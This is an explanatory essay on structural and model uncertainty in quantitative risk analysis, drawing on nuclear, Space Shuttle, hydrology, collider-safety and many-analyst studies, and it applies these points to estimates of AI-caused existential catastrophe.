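# Structural uncertainty in quantitative risk models and in estimates of AI-caused catastrophe

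## The parts of a risk model and the kinds of uncertainty in it

A quantitative risk model estimates the probability of an unwanted outcome, such as a reactor meltdown or the ruin of an insurance company. Engineers and actuaries build these models mostly for outcomes too rare to estimate by counting past cases. A nuclear plant, for example, has no series of meltdowns from which to calculate a yearly rate, but people have counted pump failures and can make a decent guess at how often an operator misses an alarm. The analyst therefore splits the meltdown into smaller events like these, estimates the probability of each, and combines the estimates using the rules of probability.

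Every quantitative risk model has parameters and a structure. The parameters are the numbers that go into the model, such as the chance that a given pump fails to start. The structure is the set of events and quantities in the model and the rules that connect them. An analyst can get either one wrong, and a wrong structure can change the result by more than any plausible change to the parameters.

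Researchers have recently used the same method to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) destroys humanity or permanently takes control away from it. They have no past cases to check the estimate against, so it depends heavily on how they set up the model.

### Splitting an outcome and putting it back together

Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 that a risk be defined as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. This definition is a common starting point, and *Model Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2016) uses it.

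Analysts usually draw the scenarios as trees. For a fault tree, they begin with the unwanted outcome (the "top event") and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach events whose likelihood they can estimate. For an event tree, they begin with a trigger, such as a loss of outside power, and work forwards, adding a branch at each point where a safeguard works or fails.

In an AND structure, the outcome occurs only if every listed step occurs. The analyst multiplies conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a plant has a 2% chance of losing outside power this year, and its emergency generator then has a 5% chance of failing to start, the chance of both is 0.1%. The 5% has to be the generator's failure rate during a real power loss, which may be higher than its rate in tests because the loss may happen during a storm.

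In an OR structure, any one of the events is enough to cause the outcome. Borgonovo and colleagues use a toy example of a reactor whose core melts in an earthquake if the water pumps fail or a wall gives way. If the events are independent and have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of the outcome is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The choice between the two structures matters a lot when there are many events. Five required steps at 80% each give a 33% chance of the outcome, while five independent routes at 20% each give 67%.

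Some inputs are frequencies from records. Others are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, stated as probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a mission to Mars, which happens once, so a probability of success can only express someone's confidence. The same is true of an AI catastrophe. Hofer and Hoffman, writing about reactor safety and environmental models, warned that "probability" has a different meaning when it describes random variation than when it describes lack of knowledge. Both meanings are often used in the same tree.

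When the inputs are uncertain, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the answers shows how much uncertainty the inputs create in the result. In the ordinary version, every run uses the same tree and only the input values change.

### What counts as the outcome

The top event is also a structural choice, and for AI it needs careful wording. Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold power over them. A disaster that killed billions of people would be neither if civilisation fully recovered.

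Published AI estimates usually give the chance of existential catastrophe, but they are easily misquoted as the chance that everyone dies. Such an estimate sets only an upper limit on the chance of extinction, which equals the estimate multiplied by the share of existential catastrophes in which nobody survives. If the estimate is 10%, the chance of extinction is 5% if half of those catastrophes end in extinction, and 0.5% if one in twenty do.

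### Four kinds of uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk models to regulate reactors, so it has had to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty in them. Its 2017 guidance first separates out randomness in the world, called aleatory uncertainty. Even an analyst who knew a pump's failure rate exactly could not tell whether the pump would start tonight. The model's probabilities already express this uncertainty.

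Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory or epistemic is partly up to the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty aleatory when the modeller sees no prospect of reducing it, and epistemic (a matter of knowledge) when more data or a better model might reduce it. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two also mix. The wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so Li and colleagues treat even the model of the randomness as a product of limited knowledge.

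The remaining kinds are all about knowledge. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values for the inputs of a given model. Structural uncertainty, which the NRC calls model uncertainty, means not knowing which model form is right, including which events and dependencies belong in it. (The term has another use. Hansson (2018), in *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty*, applies it to situations where people have not yet settled what they are deciding or what their options are.)

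Completeness uncertainty comes from events or routes that are missing from the model. The NRC treats it as a separate type, but it also fits within structural uncertainty, because leaving an event out is a decision about what the model contains. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's owner may know that the model leaves out earthquakes, and can then do a rough worst-case calculation to see whether the omission matters. This doesn't work for a failure mechanism that nobody has recognised, so for those the NRC relies on things like safety margins. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a scenario called "other" to make the list of scenarios formally complete. Borgonovo and colleagues accept the logic but point out that the analyst can hardly say what the consequences of "other" would be.

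These kinds of uncertainty don't get equal attention. According to the NRC, analysts have fairly mature methods for parameter uncertainty, but when they doubt the model, they typically choose one approach and build with it. In insurance, at least a generation ago, even parameter uncertainty got less rigorous treatment. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000) reports that actuaries commonly treated only the randomness inside the model rigorously, and gave much less attention to uncertainty about the parameter values or the model's form.

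### Two pumps

For example, a plant might have two backup pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each pump fails with probability 0.01 when needed. The system fails only if both pumps fail, which is an AND structure. If the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that affects both pumps, such as the same mistake by the same maintenance crew. The beta factor model, one of several in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), is a simple way to account for this. It splits a pump's failure probability *Q* into an individual part, (1 − β)*Q*, and a shared part, β*Q*, and assumes that the shared cause makes every pump fail at once. With β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the individual part is 0.009, so the chance that both pumps fail separately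 is 0.009², or 0.000081. Adding the shared part gives a total of about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the first answer.

Each pump is as reliable as before. An analyst who had only the independent model and was unsure about the 0.01 might try half and double that value, which gives a range from 0.000025 to 0.0004 for the probability that both pumps fail. With a shared cause, the probability is 0.00108, well above that range. To get the same result with independent pumps, the analyst would have to raise each pump's failure probability to about 0.033.

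The NRC's 2017 guidance includes another structural uncertainty that applies to this example, which is whether one working pump is enough in an accident or two are needed. If two are needed, the failure of either pump makes the system fail, so the AND at the top of the fault tree becomes an OR.

| Structure | Each pump fails with 0.005 | With 0.01 | With 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump is enough, independent failures | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
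| One pump is enough, 10% of failures shared | 0.00052 | 0.00108 | 0.00232 |
| Both pumps needed, independent failures | 0.00998 | 0.0199 | 0.0396 |

The ranges in the three rows don't overlap. If an analyst picked one row and ran a Monte Carlo simulation that varied the pump probability between 0.005 and 0.02, the simulation would produce a plausible-looking range for that row, but even ten million runs would never produce a value in the range of either of the other two rows.

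I chose these numbers to be easy to follow, but shared causes are a real problem.

In 1998 the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant, although plants use different kinds of pump partly so that they won't fail together. The NRC advises its analysts against modelling this sort of link explicitly, because there is so little data. Leaving the link out deliberately creates a completeness uncertainty. The NRC accepts that the models may then understate the risk, and it tells analysts to treat the gap as an uncertainty.

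### Where the borders blur

Setting β to zero in the second pump model gives the first, so the structural question of whether the pumps share causes of failure becomes a question about the value of one parameter. More generally, an analyst can write two rival models into one program, with a switch that takes the value 0 or 1, and put a credence on each setting. Borgonovo and colleagues note that analysts can sometimes recast structural uncertainty as parameter uncertainty, and the NRC concedes that there is arguably no precise line between the two.

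The distinction is still worth keeping. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a model as a set of structural assumptions plus parameters whose meaning depends on those assumptions. For example, β has no role in a model without shared causes. An analyst has to think of the shared cause before adding β, because varying the 0.01 will not reveal it.

Where analysts draw the line also affects what they report. They can include the difference between two models in the stated confidence interval or show it separately in a sensitivity analysis, which is a rerun under different assumptions. According to the National Academies' *Models, Uncertainty, and Confidence Intervals*, many analysts decide by asking whether the two models are similar enough to count as versions of one another.

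### Splitting the variance

Statisticians have an exact way to separate the two contributions. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that an analyst has several models and gives each a weight for how credible it is. If *Y* is the quantity of interest and *M* is the model, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *M*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *M*])

The first term on the right is the average of the variances within the models. The second is the variance of the models' means, so it measures how far apart the models' predictions are.

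In the pump example, suppose the two models in which one pump is enough have equal weight, and the failure probability of each pump is 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. These weights are only for illustration. In units of 10⁻⁸, the average variance within the models is about 23 and the variance between their means is about 30, for a total of 53. An analyst who used only the independent model would report a variance of 2.

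That analyst's arithmetic is correct. A study of one model has only one mean, which has no spread, so the second term is zero however wrong the model may be. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) describes a close parallel in medicine, where developers normally release a single model to predict a patient's risk. The variance between possible models is then "zero by construction", and researchers conventionally report only the other term. The rival models there are versions of one prediction model, so the comparison with rival structures is only an analogy.

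Adding more models accounts for structural uncertainty only across the models included. In one of Draper's examples, the variance within structures was 0.0338 and the variance between them was 0.0135, for a total of 0.0473. *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022) reanalyzed this example with 24 models, which differed in their variables and in the formula linking those variables to a probability. The total variance was almost three times as large, and 86% of it came from disagreement between models that shared the same linking formula.

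## How far results move when the model changes

The two-pump example used invented numbers, so it shows only that structure can matter a lot. Researchers have studied how much it matters in practice by building rival models of a single real system, giving separate teams the same plant or data set to analyse, and checking old predictions against what happened later.

### Rival pictures of the same ground

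Hydrologists use groundwater models to predict, for example, how far a new well will lower the water table. They can see the layers of sand and clay only where someone has drilled, so they have to guess how the layers run between boreholes. That guess is part of the model's structure. The parameters are numbers such as how easily water passes through each layer.

*Model uncertainty* (2005) reports a test of whether varying one model's parameters can make up for a mistake in its geology. The researchers built three models, each from a different interpretation of the geology. They calibrated each model by adjusting its parameters until its output matched measured groundwater levels and stream flows, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation on it to get a range for its predictions. The ranges differed a lot between models, as they did in the pump example. The predictions differed most for types of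 data that the researchers hadn't used for calibration.

Calibration can hide a structural mistake. Suppose one geologist draws a layer of sand 10 metres thick and another draws it 20 metres thick. If calibration makes the second layer half as permeable, both models give the same flow and water levels, so both look fine. But in the second model the same flow passes through twice the thickness, so the water moves half as fast and is twice as old when it reaches the well. *The importance of alternative conceptual models for simulation of concentrations* describes this pattern in a real system with several aquifers. Models with very different geologies gave nearly the same water levels but differed greatly in the age of the water and the concentrations of tracers dissolved in it.

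An analyst can't use a good fit to past data to decide which model to trust. *Assessment of hydrological model predictive ability given multiple conceptual geological models* describes six models of a 465 km² area that differed only in their geology. The models matched the calibration data about equally well but made very different predictions of changes in the system.

Flood engineers have a similar problem when they estimate floods larger than any on record. They fit a statistical distribution to a few decades of measurements and estimate the size of rare floods from its upper tail. Beven, Almeida and colleagues (2016), in *Epistemic uncertainties and natural hazard risk assessment*, point out that the choice of distribution essentially controls that tail, and so the estimated risk. Countries often choose the distribution by convention. Britain adopted one standard distribution in 1975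 and recommended a different one in 1999, partly because the old one implied an upper limit on flood size at more sites.

Two curves for a made-up river might agree that the flow exceeds 100 cubic metres per second in one year out of ten, and 200 in one year out of a hundred. With an exponential tail, the flow exceeds 400 in one year out of 10,000, but with a power-law tail it does so ten times as often, in one year out of 1,000. Fifty years of data would be unlikely to show which curve is right.

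### Ranking model choice against the inputs

In *Weighing the importance of model uncertainty against parameter uncertainty*, Rohmer, Douglas and colleagues (2014) ranked the sources of uncertainty in estimates of earthquake losses in Pointe-à-Pitre, Guadeloupe. The groundwater study compared ranges but didn't rank the sources. Estimating earthquake losses involves several steps, including working out how often earthquakes happen and how badly shaking damages buildings, and experts can disagree about which model to use. The researchers calculated variance-based sensitivity indices, which attribute a share of the variance in the losses to each uncertain parameter or choice of model.

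They found that the uncertainty would shrink greatly if experts could settle which models were right. Among all the parameters and model choices, the most influential source of uncertainty was in the seismic activity part of the calculation.

Rohmer and colleagues then checked how much this ranking depended on their assumptions. Changing the weights that experts put on the rival models changed the indices for model choice. Changing the assumed spread of the parameters could completely reorder the ranking of uncertainties in the step that estimates damage to buildings.

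The pump example has the same weakness. When each pump's failure probability was 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, the disagreement between the two models in which one pump is enough made up 57% of the variance. If the analyst is less sure about the pumps and uses 0.0025, 0.01 or 0.04 with the same weights, that share falls to 20%, even though neither model has changed. Whether structure "matters more" therefore depends on how unsure the analyst is about the inputs, which is often a matter of judgement.

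### A case where the inputs mattered more

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues got the opposite result in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, which used six models that combine an economy with a climate. The models have quite different designs. DICE treats the world as a single economy and has 25 dynamic equations, FUND has 16 regions, and IGSM includes a full simulation of the Earth's climate system.

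The researchers gave all six models the same three uncertain inputs: population growth, productivity growth, and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles). Because the larger models were too slow to run thousands of times, the modelling teams ran each model on a grid of input values, and the researchers fitted a simpler formula to each model's results. They then drew input values from the same probability distributions for all six formulas and calculated ranges for outcomes up to 2100, such as emissions, temperature and economic damage.

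Uncertainty about the three inputs appeared to matter more than the differences between the models. Productivity growth had the largest effect in most cases, because growth compounds. An economy growing at 1% a year is about 2.4 times as large after 90 years, and one growing at 2% is about 5.9 times as large. That difference affects projected emissions in any model that links them to the size of the economy.

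If anything, the comparison understated the effect of the inputs. Each model kept its own values for all its other parameters, so some of the apparent structural difference came from those values. On the other hand, Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that they covered model uncertainty only "to a limited extent". The six established climate-economy models may well leave out the same things, which comparing them can't reveal.

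The groundwater researchers had already used measurements to narrow down their parameters, and their models' predictions differed most for quantities that had not been used to calibrate them. In the climate study, by contrast, outcomes depended directly on productivity growth, which remained very uncertain because nobody can calibrate it for 2080. In general, structure should matter most when data have narrowed the inputs but the prediction goes beyond those data, or when the rival models differ on which events can happen at all. Inputs should matter most when they are very uncertain and every model uses them in roughly the same way.

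### Several teams, one plant

In the studies so far, researchers chose which models to compare, but in a benchmark exercise, separate teams each build their own. This is closer to what happens when a company hires one consultant rather than another.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, organised a series of these exercises for nuclear safety in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, covering system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability, and sequences of events. In the second, which dealt with shared causes of failure like those in the pump example, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, working from a common set of problems (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). The human reliability exercise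 had fifteen teams from eleven countries (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainties and eventually get analysts to agree on procedures.

A later European project, ASSURANCE, did the same for an ammonia storage plant. The partners analysed the plant independently, with the same input data and boundary conditions but their own methods and assumptions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues describe the results in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*.

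No two partners used exactly the same method to look for possible accidents. They all found the most severe ones, but each also listed some that others had missed. The partners then agreed on 11 reference accidents so that they could compare their calculations, which removed some of the structural disagreement before anyone had calculated a probability.

The results still differed a lot. Six teams estimated how often a pressurised ammonia tank would rupture, and some of their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. The partners also mapped the area where a person who stayed outdoors all year would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from an accident. The boundaries of these areas were far apart, and the largest area was about 2 km across.

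Lauridsen and colleagues could explain a good part of this, and structure was only part of the explanation. They traced the tenfold differences in frequency to the teams' data sources, how they used the same source, and how they read the plant data, which are mostly disagreements about inputs. They tried to separate the effect of the models from the effect of missing events, but concluded that this was hardly possible. To isolate the models, they would have needed every team to use the same inputs, but the teams' lists of events only partly overlapped.

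The exercise probably exaggerated the spread somewhat. The partners could visit the plant only once and had to send all their questions through the coordinators, so they misunderstood some details that an ordinary consultant would have cleared up with the staff.

### Several teams, one data set

Social scientists have gone further and held the data constant as well. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest.

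The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of other factors to adjust for, and all of them received feedback from other teams before submitting their final analysis. Neither the teams' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the spread. Peer ratings of the quality of each analysis didn't explain it either, so keeping only the best-rated teams wouldn't have narrowed the range.

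The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was because it reflects only the two most extreme of the 29 answers. More than two thirds of the teams agreed on the direction of the effect. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and objected to the sweeping conclusions many people had drawn from it.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger version with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Earlier projects had had little success in explaining such differences, so Breznau and colleagues recorded every step of each team's work and measured the researchers' skills and beliefs.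 They expected this to explain far more of the variation, but the teams' choices in designing their tests still explained very little.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data had two main measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects as different as pensions, housing and unemployment. Immigration could easily reduce support for one and not for another, so two teams with opposite answers might both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce an ordinary research situation, in which someone has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

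Engzell's objection is a good one, but it doesn't help a risk analyst much. If the teams disagree because they chose to measure different things, the disagreement comes from how they defined the outcome, which is one of the structural choices in a risk model.

These studies measure disagreement, which differs from error because twenty-nine teams can agree and all be wrong. Measuring error requires comparing predictions with what happened.

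### Reactors since 1975

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern, full-scope risk model of nuclear power plants, estimated that a US reactor would have a core-melt accident about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its stated error bounds were much too narrow.

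Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the study's estimate with the accident record. They counted three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the risk in 1975 was between four and ten times the study's estimate.

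The study did not cover the main causes of two of the accidents. At Three Mile Island, the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not included when it estimated the chance that the core would get no emergency cooling water. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk models of the time left out. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted, so on their reading the model's numbers were about right and its mistake was leaving out other risks.

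That reading is plausible, but it rests on very few accidents. At the study's rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more about 4% of the time. The prediction was also for US plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The count depends on whether we count accidents or reactors. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives five, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. It's also much easier after the accidents than before them to decide which risks were "known".

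### The Space Shuttle

A 1969 NASA report, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, called for the Space Shuttle to have crew safety comparable to that of commercial jets. According to collectSPACE, when the Shuttle began flying, managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia was lost in 2003.

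In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) later used NASA's own risk model, with what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of earlier launches. Benjamin and colleagues give her figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. collectSPACE reports slightly higher figures from NASA's retrospective assessment, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen.

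The table compares these with other estimates that Benjamin and colleagues collected. The last column is simple arithmetic from the figures beside it.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Limited risk model, 1985 | 1 in 131 | 17% |
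| NASA engineers | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA in hindsight | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

The managers' figure is about ten thousand times lower than the one NASA reached in hindsight. But people had made much better estimates before the accident, so the problem was partly that NASA's managers believed the wrong one of several estimates.

The models also left out some ways the vehicle could fail. Benjamin and colleagues describe both accidents as underappreciated interactions between parts of the vehicle. On Challenger, hot gas escaped past a seal in a booster rocket and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank made a hole in the wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Testing each subsystem separately tends to miss such accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the effect by removing from Hamlin's model what NASA had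 learned from the two accidents. The full model's estimate of the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times the reduced model's.

Some later changes would have been just as hard to anticipate. To comply with a workplace-safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon in applying the foam to the tank. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after accidents had made those causes obvious.

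The hindsight figure also comes from a model, though, and the flight record doesn't clearly support it over the engineers' guess of 1 in 100. At NASA's retrospective rates, the Shuttle had only a 7% chance of surviving its first 24 flights, which it did. The probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 0.7% at those rates and about 0.8% at a risk of 1 in 100. Those 25 flights are strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000, which gives the same sequence a probability of 0.001%.

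### Which models get a second look

People re-examined the reactor and Shuttle models because cores had melted and crews had died. Models re-examined after disasters are not a random sample, so averaging their errors would exaggerate how wrong risk models usually are. People rarely re-examine models of systems that never fail, and doing so would show little about whether the models were accurate. A dam standing for 80 years is consistent with an annual failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but a dam with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 would also have a 92% chance of lasting that long.

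Comparisons between models have a milder version of the problem, because researchers who want to study rival models of a site's geology are likely to choose a site whose geology is disputed.

Rockets give a somewhat fairer sample because they fail often enough to count the failures. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999. They looked at how the failure rates of three early rocket families fell as engineers found and fixed hidden faults, and used this to compare the total risk at the start with the part that came from known causes.

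For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were developed in a great hurry, the total was about ten times the known part. For the American Atlas, developed under somewhat less pressure, it was about three times. For Delta, the two were roughly equal. Delta was based on an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Thor's flights exposed most of the hidden faults before Delta flew, and Delta's designers replaced the components that had proved unreliable.

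Benjamin and colleagues chose these three families, and they inferred the "known" risk from a curve rather than taking it from a risk model written before the first launch. The figures are still useful because they include a case where very little was missing. They suggest that a risk model can easily leave out most of the risk of a new and hurried design, but may leave out hardly any for a design with a long record of failures and repairs.

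## What a possible model error does to a very small probability

People make mistakes in risk models far more often than one time in a billion. If a model that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion is mistaken, the real chance could be thousands of times higher. Multiplying the model's answer by ten therefore doesn't help much here, though it might be a reasonable correction for a model of a new rocket built in a hurry.

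### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a safety report gives the probability of disaster on the condition that its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability without that condition. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

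The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the probability that the argument is unsound, and P(X | not A), the probability of disaster in that case.

Suppose a report says one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand and the fallback at one in ten thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. (Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both guesses, which gives just over one in a million.)

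Refining the model hardly changes the total probability of disaster. If the analysts found more evidence and cut their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about 1%. Even an argument that the disaster is impossible would leave the one in ten million chance that comes from a possible flaw.

The correction for possible model error is tiny in absolute terms, so it matters only when the stakes are enormous. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire can be ignored, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths.

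### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate roughly how often papers are flawed. Earlier researchers had found a raw retraction rate of 6.3 per 100,000 in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices the problem.

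This is a loose guide because some retractions are for misconduct, physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and a retracted paper can still have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues make a little more progress by splitting soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. These conditions cover more than structural uncertainty, since an arithmetic mistake is not a bad choice of parameter or structure.

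Ord and colleagues use hospital records as evidence of how often calculations go wrong. In these records, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Their example of a bad model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Their example of a bad theory is the one behind Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he made before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

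### The particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many at much higher energies, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. Using an influential version of this argument, physicists estimated the risk to be below two in a billion per year of operation.

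That argument took around 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the two-in-a-billion figure, but that is true only if the yearly chance of disaster, given an error, is above roughly one in 1.5 million.

The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe it if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this, using another analysis of the physics, and arrived at an upper limit of one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. Experts had relied on a flawed safety argument for years, as Ord and colleagues warn can happen, but fixing it gave no reason to think the collider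 was dangerous.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁷ for the figure to make up most of the total probability.

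The written safety analysis by Mangano and Steven Giddings gave no probability and relied on several arguments in sequence. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case we would already know from cosmic rays that they are harmless. If they are both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

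Ord and colleagues approve of this approach because if one argument fails, the next can still hold. The approach helps less if the arguments rest on the same theory and can fail together, just as the two backup pumps gave less protection when they shared a cause of failure.

Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case was incomplete. With 6.5 billion people at risk, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires that the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, be less than 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, though they had no argument that the figure was above 0.15%. The calculation is useful for showing what a complete safety case would have to establish, but it doesn't estimate the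 danger.

### Why the correction can go either way

Ord and colleagues argue that when a model gives a probability as small as one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in the model raises the estimate, because practically any fallback estimate is higher. They agree that in general a mistake in a model could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see. Allowing for a flaw changes the model's figure by

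P(not A) × (fallback − model's figure)

The estimate rises if the fallback is above the model's figure and falls if it is below.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. For moderately high estimates, Ord and colleagues expect the correction for model error to be trivial, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, but this assumes the argument is very likely to be sound. No one has been able to test a model of an AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, so a reader might reasonably give such a model even odds of being sound.

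The table compares such a model, with a figure of 5%, to the one-in-a-billion report.

| Fallback probability | Model says one in a billion, 0.1% chance of a flaw | Model says 5%, 50% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 30% | 1 in 3,300 | 17.5% |

Every result in the middle column is higher than the model's own figure. In the last column, a fallback of 1% lowers the estimate to 3% and a fallback of 30% raises it to 17.5%, although the model and the reader's trust in it are the same in both cases. At even odds that the model is right, the estimate can be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%, depending on the fallback.

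The fallback probability can't come from the model, because it applies only if the model is wrong. An analyst has to choose it, either from outside evidence, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, or by adding a catch-all branch to the model for possibilities it doesn't name. Two people who agree on every step of an AI risk model can end up with estimates that differ by a factor of nearly six because they chose different fallbacks. The possibility of model error isn't by itself a reason to be more or less worried about AI.

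### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The discussion so far has assumed that a model is either sound or unsound. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a subtler case, in which the analyst has the right type of model but has to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data. He calls this structural uncertainty. It starts as parameter uncertainty in the sense used here, but it changes the shape of the whole distribution.

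*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses a model with two dates, now and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption after climate damage is an uncertain amount, *C*. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poorer. Its value (the marginal utility) is *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

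Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. This amount is proportional to the average of *C*^(−η) over all possible futures.

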